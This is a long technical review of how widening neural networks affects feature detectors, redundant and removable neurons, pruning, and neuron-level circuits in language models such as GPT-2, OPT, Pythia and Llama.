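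### More neurons with the same number of weights

Widening a layer normally adds weights as well as neurons, so an improvement could come from either. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, separated the two by adding neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. Their simplest task has 32 inputs that are each true or false, arranged in eight clauses of four. The answer is "yes" if all four inputs in at least one clause are true:

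(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈) or …

A single ReLU neuron can detect a clause. With weights of 1 on the clause's four inputs and a constant of −3, it has activity 1 if all four are true (counting true as 1 and false as 0) and activity 0 otherwise. If the same neuron also has weights of 1 on the four inputs of a second clause, any four true inputs among the eight will activate it, even if neither clause is true. If every input is true half the time, the neuron is active 64% of the time, but at least one clause is true only 12% of the time.

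Kong and colleagues first trained a network with eight neurons. They then split each neuron into two, giving both halves the original weights but letting each keep only half of the 32 inputs. Since this also duplicated the output weights, they removed the smallest weights until the total number was the same as before. All the networks, including the original, then continued training:

| Network | Neurons | Accuracy |
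|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split so that each clause stays together | 16 | 99.4% |

The original network had clear detectors for some of the eight clauses but mixed the others together. After the split that kept clauses together, the network had a clear detector for every clause.

Eight neurons would in principle have been enough, one for each clause, but training did not find this arrangement in the original network. This is not surprising, because if each neuron settled on a clause at random, as in the theorem by Abedsoltan and colleagues, eight neurons would cover all eight clauses only about 0.24% of the time. Extra neurons may help partly by making a good solution easier to find, as they did for student networks learning from a teacher network.

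The random split helped even though it used no knowledge of the clauses. Two clauses can interfere fully in one neuron only if it receives all eight of their inputs, which rarely happens after the inputs are divided. Kong and colleagues estimate that splitting each neuron into α parts reduces the expected number of such collisions by a factor of about α^(2k−1), where k is the number of inputs per clause. With α = 2 and k = 4, the factor is 128.

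But a random split also breaks up clauses. If each neuron's inputs are divided independently into two random halves of 16, all four inputs of a clause stay together about 10% of the time. With eight original neurons, there is about a 43% chance that no half receives the complete clause. Several neurons can still detect such a clause jointly, but the broken clauses probably explain much of the gap between 88.7% and 99.4%.

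To measure interference more directly, Kong and colleagues calculated each feature's capacity. If Wᵢ is the list of weights that connects feature i to the neurons, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / (the sum of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² over all features j, including i itself).

A feature's capacity is 1 if its list is perpendicular to those of all other features, and ½ if it shares its list with exactly one other feature. The split networks had a higher total capacity, and the networks whose capacity rose most also tended to gain the most accuracy.

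Splitting neurons also improved accuracy on photographs, including in networks that classified CIFAR-100 pictures from the output of a pretrained image model. The gains shrank as the number of neurons grew, but much less if the number of classes grew too, as one would expect if splitting helps by relieving a shortage of neurons. But on these pictures, splits based on estimated groups of features did no better than random ones, so the experiments do not show that the new neurons matched recognisable features.

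The extra neurons alone were not enough. In a control experiment, Kong and colleagues kept the number of neurons and non-zero weights the same but let the inputs of the split neurons overlap, and these networks generally did worse than those with separate inputs. A neuron that never receives the inputs for a feature cannot mix that feature with others, but an ordinary wide layer does not restrict its neurons' inputs in this way.

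### Which differences could explain the conflict?

The experiments start from very different ratios of neurons to features. Kong and colleagues' network had one neuron per clause, and AlexNet's last convolutional layer had 256 neurons for a task with 365 kinds of scene. Extra neurons relieve a shortage in those networks. Gilboa and Gur-Ari's narrow MNIST layer already had two neurons per digit, and the wide one had about 205 per digit. Most of those neurons were unnecessary for the task, so superposition gives no reason to expect clearer detectors in the wide layer. The width at which detectors are clearest may depend on the task, and a layer of 768 neurons could be narrow for scenes but extremely wide for digits.

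The networks also differ in how their neurons are connected. Gilboa and Gur-Ari studied a fully connected layer, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer and can respond weakly to many features. A convolutional neuron receives only a patch of the picture at a time, and Kong and colleagues' split neurons receive only part of the input. Both restrictions could favour specialised neurons at widths where a fully connected layer would spread each feature across many neurons.

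Training settings could affect how clear feature neurons are at any width. In *Network Dissection*, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the activities in each layer during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors. *Network Dissection* suggests that the technique lets a layer rotate its features away from individual neurons more easily. Training without dropout produced fewer object detectors and more texture detectors. Casper and colleagues' ResNet18 and Inception-v3 networks all used batch normalisation, which may have made feature neurons less clear at both widths and hidden a difference between the narrow and wide networks.

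The step size is the easiest of these explanations to test. One could repeat the CIFAR-10 comparison with µP, so that neurons move equally far at every width, and examine all 2,048 neurons instead of a sample. If clear car detectors then appeared in the wide layer, the original result would have come from the training settings or the sampling. If none appeared, the case for a distributed code in wide layers would be much stronger.

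## How much of a trained wide network is redundant?

Researchers can look for redundant and removable neurons without knowing what any of them detects. Casper and colleagues showed that a neuron can be one without being the other, then counted both kinds in trained networks of different widths.

### Redundant neurons that one cannot simply delete

Take a narrow network whose last hidden layer has the activities u and the output weights θ, both lists of numbers, so that the output is θ·u. Casper and colleagues doubled this layer in three ways that leave the output exactly the same:

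| Activities after doubling | Output weights | Does the layer gain redundant neurons? | Does it gain removable neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and u again | θ and 0 | Yes | Yes |
| u and unrelated activities v | θ and 0 | No | Yes |
| u and u again | ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b) | Yes | No, if b is large |

For the last row, suppose the narrow layer has one neuron, with activity 1 and output weight 1, and b = 99. The two copies then have output weights of 50 and −49. Deleting the first copy changes the output from 1 to −49, and deleting the second changes it from 1 to 50. Each copy is redundant because the other has the same activity, but a researcher who deletes one must also change the other's output weight to 1.

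*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) gives the general rule for widening a network by copying its neurons. The copies behave exactly like the originals if and only if the weights from all copies of a neuron to each later neuron add up to the original weight.

A wide network can also compute a simple function without any spare neurons. In an example from Casper and colleagues, the label equals the first digit of a binary input, which always indicates whether the remaining digits contain an odd number of 1s. One neuron can read the first digit. But with ten remaining digits, a layer could instead use 1,024 neurons, one for each possible pattern of those digits, and each neuron would determine the answer for its own pattern. Width alone therefore doesn't make neurons redundant or removable, and only measurements can show whether trained networks have many such neurons.

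### Networks from a quarter to four times the usual width

Casper and colleagues trained ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, and small fully connected networks on artificial data. They varied the width from a quarter of the usual width to four times it. Their hardware could not train a complete Inception-v3 wider than usual, so they widened a single layer of that network instead.

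To count removable neurons, they deleted neurons at random and estimated how many they could delete before 20% of the network's labels for test images changed. To count redundant neurons, they applied PCA to each layer's activities and found how many components accounted for 95% of the variance. If a layer of 500 neurons needs 200 components, 300 of its neurons count as redundant.

They summarised the results as a gain, the average factor by which the number of redundant or removable neurons grows when the width doubles. In an untrained network with random weights, the expected gain is 2, so the counts grow in proportion to the width. A gain above 2 means that these neurons make up a growing share of the layer.

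The gain exceeded 2 in all cases except redundancy in Inception-v3 and removability in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels. In the ImageNet networks, the number of removable neurons grew much faster than the width, while the number of redundant neurons grew about as fast as the width.

Most of the added neurons may be necessary even when the gain is above 2. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons has 20 redundant ones, and the gain is 2.2. After four doublings, the layer has 1,600 neurons, of which about 469 are redundant. The redundant share has risen from 20% to 29%, but the number of non-redundant neurons has also risen, from 80 to 1,131. In every network, Casper and colleagues found that the number of neurons that were not redundant or not removable kept increasing, but less than doubled with each doubling of width.

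The starting weights influenced which kind of neuron became more common. In AlexNets that differed only in their starting weights, widening with one scheme made the network much more resistant to random deletions but barely raised the correlations between neurons. With another scheme, the correlations rose sharply and resistance to deletions improved much less. In the small networks with 10,000 inputs, the smallest starting weights led to the most redundancy, as one would expect from condensation.

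Casper and colleagues also trained AlexNet and ResNet56 networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which leave nothing general to learn. Networks of at least the usual width still fitted more than 99% of the labels, and the number of redundant neurons again more than doubled with each doubling of width. Growing redundancy therefore cannot by itself explain why wide networks do well on new images. Changing the batch size or step size, or training past convergence, made little difference to the trends.

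PCA can count a neuron as redundant even if it carries unique information, because a neuron whose activity varies little may fall within the 5% of variance left out. Random deletion can fail to distinguish many copies from a distributed code, since both can survive it, as the example of the 1,000-neuron layer at the start showed.

### Can a random part of a layer replace the whole?

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, set the activities of the rest to zero, and measured the network's error without retraining it. They repeated this 500 times for each subset size.

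Once the selection was large enough, it performed about as well as a complete network of that width that they had trained separately. It also had three properties that a smaller selection lacked:

- It classified almost all the training images correctly.
- A weighted combination of its activities reconstructed almost all the variation in the full layer.
- The remaining reconstruction errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons, like independent noise.

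Doimo and colleagues called such a selection a clone. Two clones carry the same information about the picture and differ only by a little noise. The last column of the table divides the width by the approximate size of a clone:

| Task | Network | Width of last hidden layer | Neurons in a clone | Number of clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even MNIST digit | Fully connected, four hidden layers | 512 | About 50 | 10 |
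| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Wide-ResNet-28 | 512 | About 100 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Wide-ResNet-28 | 1,024 | About 200 | 5 |

A DenseNet40, another convolutional network, behaved similarly on CIFAR-10.

Almost any large enough random selection of neurons can serve as a clone, so a clone has no fixed members. This is evidence against a last hidden layer with a single car detector and hundreds of idle neurons, because a random 100 of the 512 neurons would include that detector only 20% of the time. The layer would need about 20 car detectors for such a selection to include at least one 99% of the time. But the car information could also be spread over all 512 neurons without a clear detector, so the experiment does not distinguish many detectors from a distributed code.

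Clones depend on the width of the whole network. When Doimo and colleagues widened only the last hidden layer of a narrow Wide-ResNet-28, the test error hardly changed. When they widened the earlier layers of a DenseNet40 but kept the last hidden layer at 128 channels, 16 random neurons from that layer were enough to fit the training images.

### How redundant neurons can reduce errors

Wider networks made fewer errors even after they had enough neurons for several clones. Doimo and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 of the widest networks and treated the error of this average as the lowest that widening could achieve. For both random selections of neurons and complete networks, the error above that level shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons, so quadrupling the width roughly halved it. For selections smaller than a clone, the error fell faster, presumably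 because each added neuron still contributed new features.

Averaging explains how neurons with no new information can help. Suppose clone i gives a score of f + εᵢ, where f is what all the clones have in common and εᵢ is its own noise, with mean 0 and variance σ². If the next layer averages k clones, the noise in the result is (ε₁ + … + ε_k)/k. The variances of independent noises add up, and dividing a quantity by k divides its variance by k², so

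variance of the average = (σ² + … + σ²)/k² = kσ²/k² = σ²/k.

For example, let f = 1 and σ = 1, and suppose the network is right whenever the score is positive. With Gaussian noise, one clone is wrong about 16% of the time. The average of four clones has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is wrong 2.3% of the time, and the average of 16 is wrong about 0.003% of the time. Each clone is redundant in the sense that one could reconstruct its signal from another, but deleting 15 of them would make the network much less reliable.

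Averaging clones removes their noise only if the noise is independent. If the noises of any two clones have a correlation of c, the variance of the average over k clones is σ² × (c + (1 − c)/k). With c = 0.1, the variance never falls below a tenth of σ², however wide the layer is. For exact copies, c = 1 and averaging doesn't reduce the variance at all. Redundant neurons therefore have to differ slightly from one another to reduce errors.

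The number of clones, k, is proportional to the width, w, so the typical size of the noise, σ/√k, falls as 1/√w. Doimo and colleagues take this to explain the error curve, but the explanation needs a further condition. The mean squared error depends on the variance, which falls faster, as 1/w. The number of misclassified pictures can fall as 1/√w if the noise-free score is right even for pictures close to the boundary between two classes, because the share of pictures that noise pushes to the wrong side is then proportional to the noise's typical size. Mario Geiger and co-workers had measured the faster 1/w decline in networks trained without weight decay, and Doimo and colleagues suggest that weight decay may account for the difference.

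The benefit in these networks was also small. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Wide-ResNet-28 rose from 95.2% with 128 neurons in the last hidden layer to 95.9% with 256 and 96.1% with 512.

### Does redundancy require weight decay?

Doimo and colleagues found clones only when they trained with weight decay and the network fitted all its training images. Without weight decay, the reconstruction errors in a Wide-ResNet-28 of the same width stayed correlated, and the test error of random selections did not follow the 1/√w curve. Clones also needed long training. With weight decay, this network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data, but selections of 128 neurons needed up to 20 more passes.

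The widest ResNet50 trained on ImageNet in the study had no clones. Its last hidden layer had 8,192 neurons, four times the usual number, but the network still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Even half of those neurons were not enough to reconstruct all the relevant variation in the layer.

Casper and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their AlexNets, the number of redundant neurons grew without any regularisation, and adding weight decay, dropout or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) changed the trend only modestly.

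Much of the conflict arises because the two groups measured different things. Suppose 100 of a layer's 512 neurons can reconstruct 95% of its variance. PCA then needs at most 100 components to do the same, so Casper and colleagues would count at least 412 redundant neurons, whatever the remaining 5% contains. By Doimo and colleagues' criterion, the layer has clones if that 5% is independent noise, but not if it contains features that the 100 neurons miss. Weight decay could therefore create clones without changing the PCA count much.

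Casper and colleagues also averaged redundancy over all layers and tracked how it grew with width, whereas the test for clones checks whether part of one layer can do the whole task. On ImageNet the two papers' findings hardly conflict, since the redundant share of ResNet18 and Inception-v3 stayed roughly constant as the networks got wider.

This cannot settle the matter, because the two groups tested regularisation on different networks and neither used the other's measure. In theory, weight decay does play a role in at least one kind of redundancy. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) analyses SGD with added noise and weight decay in an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. It proves that, as the noise shrinks to zero, the trained neurons line up along a finite number of directions, however weak the weight decay is, so all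 the active neurons beyond that number must be copies.

That number is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two sets. Like the bound of de Dios and Bruna, this bound is usually far too large to guarantee copies in a layer of practical size. But in an experiment with two inputs, the 1,000 neurons gathered along only a few directions. These neurons would not give the benefit of averaging, because exact copies have no independent noise.

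### Redundancy depends on the task

A layer without clones for its own task can still be highly redundant for an easier one. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took networks trained on ImageNet, kept random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer, and trained a new output layer on them for another task. The table shows roughly how many neurons were enough for 90% of the full layer's accuracy, calculated from the shares that they report:

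| Network | Width of last hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers (102 kinds) | Pets (37 breeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 100 | 260 | 260 | 50 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 200 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 100 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 200 | 800 | 800 | 200 |

About 90% of ResNet50's neurons were unnecessary for CIFAR-10, but only about 20% were unnecessary for flowers. A redundancy percentage therefore means little without the task it was measured on.

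The number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the width. VGG16's last hidden layer is eight times as wide as ResNet18's but needs only two to four times as many neurons. These networks differ in more than width, so Nanda and colleagues also narrowed the last hidden layer and retrained the network, which reduced redundancy considerably. WideResNet50-2 and ResNet50 have last hidden layers of the same width, but WideResNet50-2 has wider earlier layers and needs roughly half as many neurons from its last hidden layer. This agrees with the finding that redundancy depends on the whole network.

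The information was spread evenly. Above a certain size, a random subset of k neurons did about as well as the k largest principal components of the full layer, and different random subsets gave almost the same accuracy. Training methods that discourage correlations between neurons did not change the amount of redundancy. Nanda and colleagues suggest redundancy may be inevitable once the last hidden layer is wide enough.

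### Pruning and lottery tickets

Long before these measurements, engineers knew they could delete, or prune, much of a trained network. They usually deleted individual weights, not whole neurons, and could often remove more than 90% of the weights without losing accuracy. But if they trained such a sparse network from new random weights, it did worse than the original.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that the weights left after pruning a network could learn well on their own if they were reset to their original starting values. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest, and trained again. Repeating this several times produced "winning tickets", sparse networks with 10–20% of the original weights or fewer that matched the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. In a fully connected network for MNIST, a ticket with 21%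 of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With new random starting weights, the same sparse network learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy.

A recent replication, *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), had less dramatic results. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 reached 84.87% accuracy with all its weights, 84.74% with 30% of them, and 83.72% with 10%. The network with 10% of the weights reached only 80.92% when trained from new starting values.

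Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD finds and trains a subset of weights whose initial values happen to suit training. If so, a wider network has an advantage because it contains more such subsets. This resembles the idea that a few neurons are useful and many are idle, but deleting weights doesn't necessarily remove neurons. If a layer has 1,000 neurons with 100 inputs each, deleting 90% of the weights can leave all 1,000 neurons with ten inputs each.

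Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, proved how large the difference can be in untrained networks. They asked how wide a random ReLU layer must be for deletions alone to turn it into a good approximation of a single chosen ReLU neuron. For d inputs and a permitted error of ε, a width proportional to d × log(d/ε) is enough if one may delete individual weights, but the width must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε if one may delete only whole neurons. With d = 10, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 doubles the first width but multiplies the second by at least 100.

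Deleting whole neurons is harder because each ReLU neuron adds a bend to the output at its own fixed position. To reproduce a target neuron, one remaining neuron has to bend at almost exactly the same place, and the bends of all the others have to cancel. The theorem does not limit pruning in trained networks, where SGD can move the bends, but it shows that lottery ticket results for weights do not carry over to neurons.

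### Similar layers and the images behind them

Very wide networks can have redundant layers as well as redundant neurons. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) scored every pair of layers within each of many ResNets from 0 to 1 for how similarly the two layers represent the same pictures. Very wide or very deep networks had long runs of consecutive layers with almost the same representation, which the paper calls block structure. Narrower networks developed it too when trained on fewer pictures, so it depends on the network's size relative to its training data. Removing some of the similar layers had little effect on accuracy.

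The similar layers shared one principal component that accounted for most of their variance. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this component to a small group of pictures that activated the layers extremely strongly. These pictures had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with different starting weights. When they left the most extreme 10% of the pictures out of the comparison, the block structure disappeared. They could also prevent it during training without reducing the network's accuracy on new pictures.

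A few extreme pictures could also distort PCA counts of redundant neurons. Suppose 100 neurons vary independently, each with a variance of 1, but 1% of the pictures also shift the whole layer by a distance of 500 in one direction. These pictures add about 0.01 × 0.99 × 500² = 2,475 to the total variance, so a single component accounts for 96% of it. A count that ignores the last 5% of the variance would then classify 99 of the 100 neurons as redundant, even though all 100 vary independently on the other pictures. Whether this affected the measurements by Casper and colleagues is unknown, but the possibility is a reason to use more than one measure.

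### Measurements from 2025

Newer measurements also suggest that widening a network adds many weakly active neurons. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) examined fully connected and VGG-11 networks at 16 times their normal width and a ResNet-20 at 32 times. Most neurons were barely active, and the share of barely active neurons grew with width. *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix* (2025) found that when the first of two hidden layers was very wide, redundancy built up mainly in that layer. Accuracy improved little beyond 4,608 neurons.

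Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, separated strong and weak directions of activity. They trained small language models of the LLaMA type and varied the width of the feed-forward layers, which contain most of such a model's neurons, from one to eight times the width of the rest of the model. They then calculated the variance λᵢ along each principal component and summarised the variances in two ways:

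hard rank = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

soft rank = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …), where pᵢ is component i's share of the total variance.

If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, both ranks are 10. The hard rank depends mostly on the strongest components, while the soft rank also increases when many weak ones are present. These are the typical values for a layer:

| Model size (weights) | Narrowest and widest layer | Hard rank | Soft rank |
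|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 and 4,096 | 11 and 46 | 112 and 975 |
| 130 million | 768 and 6,144 | 14 and 53 | 135 and 1,257 |
| 250 million | 768 and 6,144 | 20 and 80 | 221 and 1,777 |

Making the layer eight times as wide raised the hard rank only about fourfold, but raised the soft rank eight- to ninefold. The redundant share of the layer therefore grows with width when measured by the hard rank, but stays about the same when measured by the soft rank. The hard rank also grew irregularly. In the smallest model, it was still 11 at six times the narrowest width, then jumped to 48 at seven times.

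The weak directions may still be useful. When Jha and Reagen made the feed-forward layers of a GPT-2 model 2.67 times as wide, its perplexity (lower means better text prediction) fell from 15.63 to 14.07. They did not remove the weak directions and measure perplexity again, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from those directions.

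## What do neurons in large language models show?

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, which gives a rough idea of how many features it needs. A language model has to continue any text, so the number of useful features is almost unlimited, and even a layer that seems very wide may have too few neurons to give each feature its own. Researchers have found dedicated, near-duplicate, idle and shared neurons in language models, sometimes all in the same model. But most of these researchers compared models that differ in depth as well as width.

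### Where a transformer's neurons are

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). They represent each token by a list of numbers that every layer can read and add to. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that attention layers mainly move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers) process the information at each token.

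The neurons are in the feed-forward layers, and each takes a token's current list of numbers, x, as its input. The layer adds a₁v₁ + … + a_N v_N to x, where aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and vᵢ is its list of output weights, which is as long as x. In many models, a feed-forward layer has four times as many neurons as x has numbers. GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 24 such layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in all.

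Large language models have far more possible features than neurons. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs of neighbouring tokens, and many pairs, such as "social security", have a meaning that their parts lack. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) argue in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that even GPT-3, with about five million neurons, can probably write about more people than it has neurons. If so, extra neurons could represent more features instead of being copies or idle.

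### Do larger models gain dedicated neurons?

Gurnee and co-workers looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and were trained on the same text. For each feature, such as "this text is in French", they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether the feature is present from the activations of a layer's neurons. They then reduced the number of neurons the probe could use from 256 to 1. If a probe with one neuron does almost as well as a probe with 256, that neuron tracks the feature by itself.

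They scored the probes on new text by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the probe's detections that are correct and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects.

On average, probes needed fewer neurons per feature in larger models. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from single neurons as the models grew, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some of the simplest properties of text, probes needed the fewest neurons in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that features can split as a model grows. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, and a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting online. A probe for capital letters would then need several neurons in the larger model,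 even though each was more specialised.

Deleting neurons gave a more direct measure of their importance. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, the increase was 0.2%. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons, which is roughly what we would expect if a fixed share of the neurons helped with French. Two models are too few to establish this relationship, and the test does not show whether the other neurons were copies of the deleted one, more specialised French neurons or parts of a distributed code.

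The probes also cannot show whether a layer has one French neuron or 50, because a one-neuron probe needs only one of them and does equally well in either case. The study is therefore evidence that detectors exist, but it does not show what the rest of the layer does. It also does not isolate the effect of width, because from the smallest model to the largest, the feed-forward layers become eight times as wide while their number rises from 6 to 32.

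Some features had no dedicated neuron. For "social security", the researchers found three neurons in one layer that each responded to the phrase but also to many unrelated ones. The sum of the three neurons' activities separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested. Sharing neurons between features works especially well for pairs of tokens, because only one pair can end at any given position.

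The code for such phrases was spread unevenly across many neurons. Between one and five neurons usually predicted a phrase clearly better than the rest, although the best 50 all did fairly well. Single neurons also did better than random mixtures of the layer's neurons, as they had in the rotation test on AlexNet. The closest equivalent to a car detector here would be a small group of neurons that also have other functions, rather than a thousand neurons that each encode the feature weakly.

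### Neurons that never fire

Idle neurons are easiest to recognise in models that use ReLU, because a ReLU neuron's activity can be exactly zero. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT, Meta's family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens from sources that included Wikipedia, legal texts and code. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. Larger models generally had more silent neurons, and their other neurons fired less often.

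The silent neurons were all in the first half of the network, where many of the active neurons responded almost exclusively to particular words. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. One such neuron responded to "weather" with or without a capital letter, and another to "school" and its variants. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons.

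Together, these detectors covered more than 10,000 tokens, but no single layer covered more than about 1,500. Each layer mostly covered tokens that the layers below it did not, so detectors in different layers were more complementary than redundant.

Like the neurons with different phases in modular addition, neurons that track a token's position in the text had similar patterns but were not redundant. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons each fired at a different set of positions, and together they covered every position.

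Among language models, the early layers of OPT come closest to having a few detectors surrounded by idle neurons. However, some of the silent neurons may detect very rare features. A neuron that fires on one token in 100 million has about an 82% chance of staying silent for 20 million tokens.

The trend cannot be attributed to width either, because the largest OPT model has layers 12 times as wide as the smallest but also has more than five times as many of them. The model with 350 million weights breaks the pattern, as it has no silent neurons. It normalises the numbers that pass between layers at a different point from the other models, so a seemingly minor design choice can affect silent neurons more than size does.

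The probing study by Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the first quarter of a model's feed-forward layers relies most heavily on superposition, which seems to conflict with the finding that OPT has unused neurons in the first half of its layers. The two model families differ in size and activation function, which may explain part of the conflict. But a layer could also have both overloaded and unused neurons. ReLU neurons that never activate receive no gradient, so SGD has no direct way to move features to them from overloaded ones.

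### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

If a feature matters enough to get its own neuron, that neuron should reappear when the same model is trained from new random weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* using five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random weights. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activity correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens.

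The best of 98,304 candidates will correlate to some extent by chance. They therefore subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. They repeated the test on two smaller models. The last column is partly calculated from the percentages:

| Model | Feed-forward layers | Neurons per layer | Share of universal neurons | Number of universal neurons |
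|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 3,072 | 4.2% | About 1,530 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 3,072 | 1.3% | About 460 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 4,096 | 1.3% | 1,253 |

The larger GPT-2 model had fewer universal neurons than the smaller one, both as a share of its neurons and in total. The researchers suggested that the share might fall with size but left the question open. Pythia-160M is a reason for caution about attributing the difference to size. It has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-2 small but less than a third as many universal neurons, so training data or other details of the design must account for that gap.

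Universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to one word, others to medical text, to places in Canada or to a comma just before the current token. Eighteen of the 26 letters each had a universal neuron that responded most strongly to that letter on its own. Universal neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally responded strongly, as one would expect of monosemantic neurons. The other neurons were active, unlike OPT's silent neurons, and their activity usually followed something close to a bell curve, which fits a mixture of many weak influences better than a detector for a single feature.

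Many of the clear neurons also had near-duplicates. In GPT-2 medium, 105 neurons responded to the start of a text, and several letters had more than one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found this puzzling, since one neuron could replace two. They considered several explanations, including weight decay and leftovers from an earlier stage of training. They compared the neurons' weights and found very few literal copies. This favours two other explanations. The neurons may respond alike to common features but differently to rare ones, or they may make partly independent errors that average out, as the clones in wide image networks do.

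GPT-2 small had more neurons with similar weights than GPT-2 medium. If width alone produced copies, one would expect GPT-2 medium, the wider model, to have more of them, though the two models also differ in depth.

A neuron can recur without being important to the model. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, therefore tested the effect of deleting the universal neurons. This significantly increased the loss, and neurons in the first layer had a disproportionate effect. Universal neurons appeared early in training, and more than 80% of them were still universal at later stages. The experiments show that these specialised neurons are stable and that the model depends on them as a group, but they do not show that it depends on each one.

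### How few neurons can do a task?

Recent work has moved from single neurons to the set of neurons that a task requires. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, matches verbs to their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

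Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to m, selected the strongest contributors, and froze all the others at their average activity. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the selected neurons active − m₀) / (m of the intact model − m₀),

where m₀ is the value of m with every neuron frozen. A result of 1 means that the selected neurons are enough. They also froze the selected neurons and left the others active. The same formula should then give 0 if the others cannot do the task.

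About 200 neurons came close to passing both tests. That is less than 0.05% of the model's feed-forward neurons, or about six per layer on average. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron once for each token position where it acted, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

This is strong evidence against a code spread evenly over whole layers, at least for this task. It also limits redundancy, because a complete set of spare copies outside the selected group should have done the task when the researchers froze the group. The group itself could still contain copies, because a method that selects one strong contributor will also select its duplicates. The neurons also need not be monosemantic, since each may have other functions in other sentences.

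Language models may have seemed to spread features widely partly because earlier studies measured those features in the wrong place. Much of that work examined the numbers that a feed-forward layer adds to x, each of which combines contributions from all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' own activities instead made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. The study does not compare widths, so it cannot show whether a wider Llama would still need 200 neurons or would need more.

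### Wider layers with the same number of weights

Jha and Reagen varied only the width of the feed-forward layers in language models, but measured whole layers rather than single neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI come closest to showing how width affects individual neurons. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then use only a few of the numbers in x, so spreading a feature over many neurons uses up scarce connections.

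Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks used two neurons. One responded to any opening quotation mark, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer then carried this information to the end of the quoted text. The whole circuit needed only nine connections. Some, but not all, of the units in the circuits were monosemantic on all the text the researchers checked.

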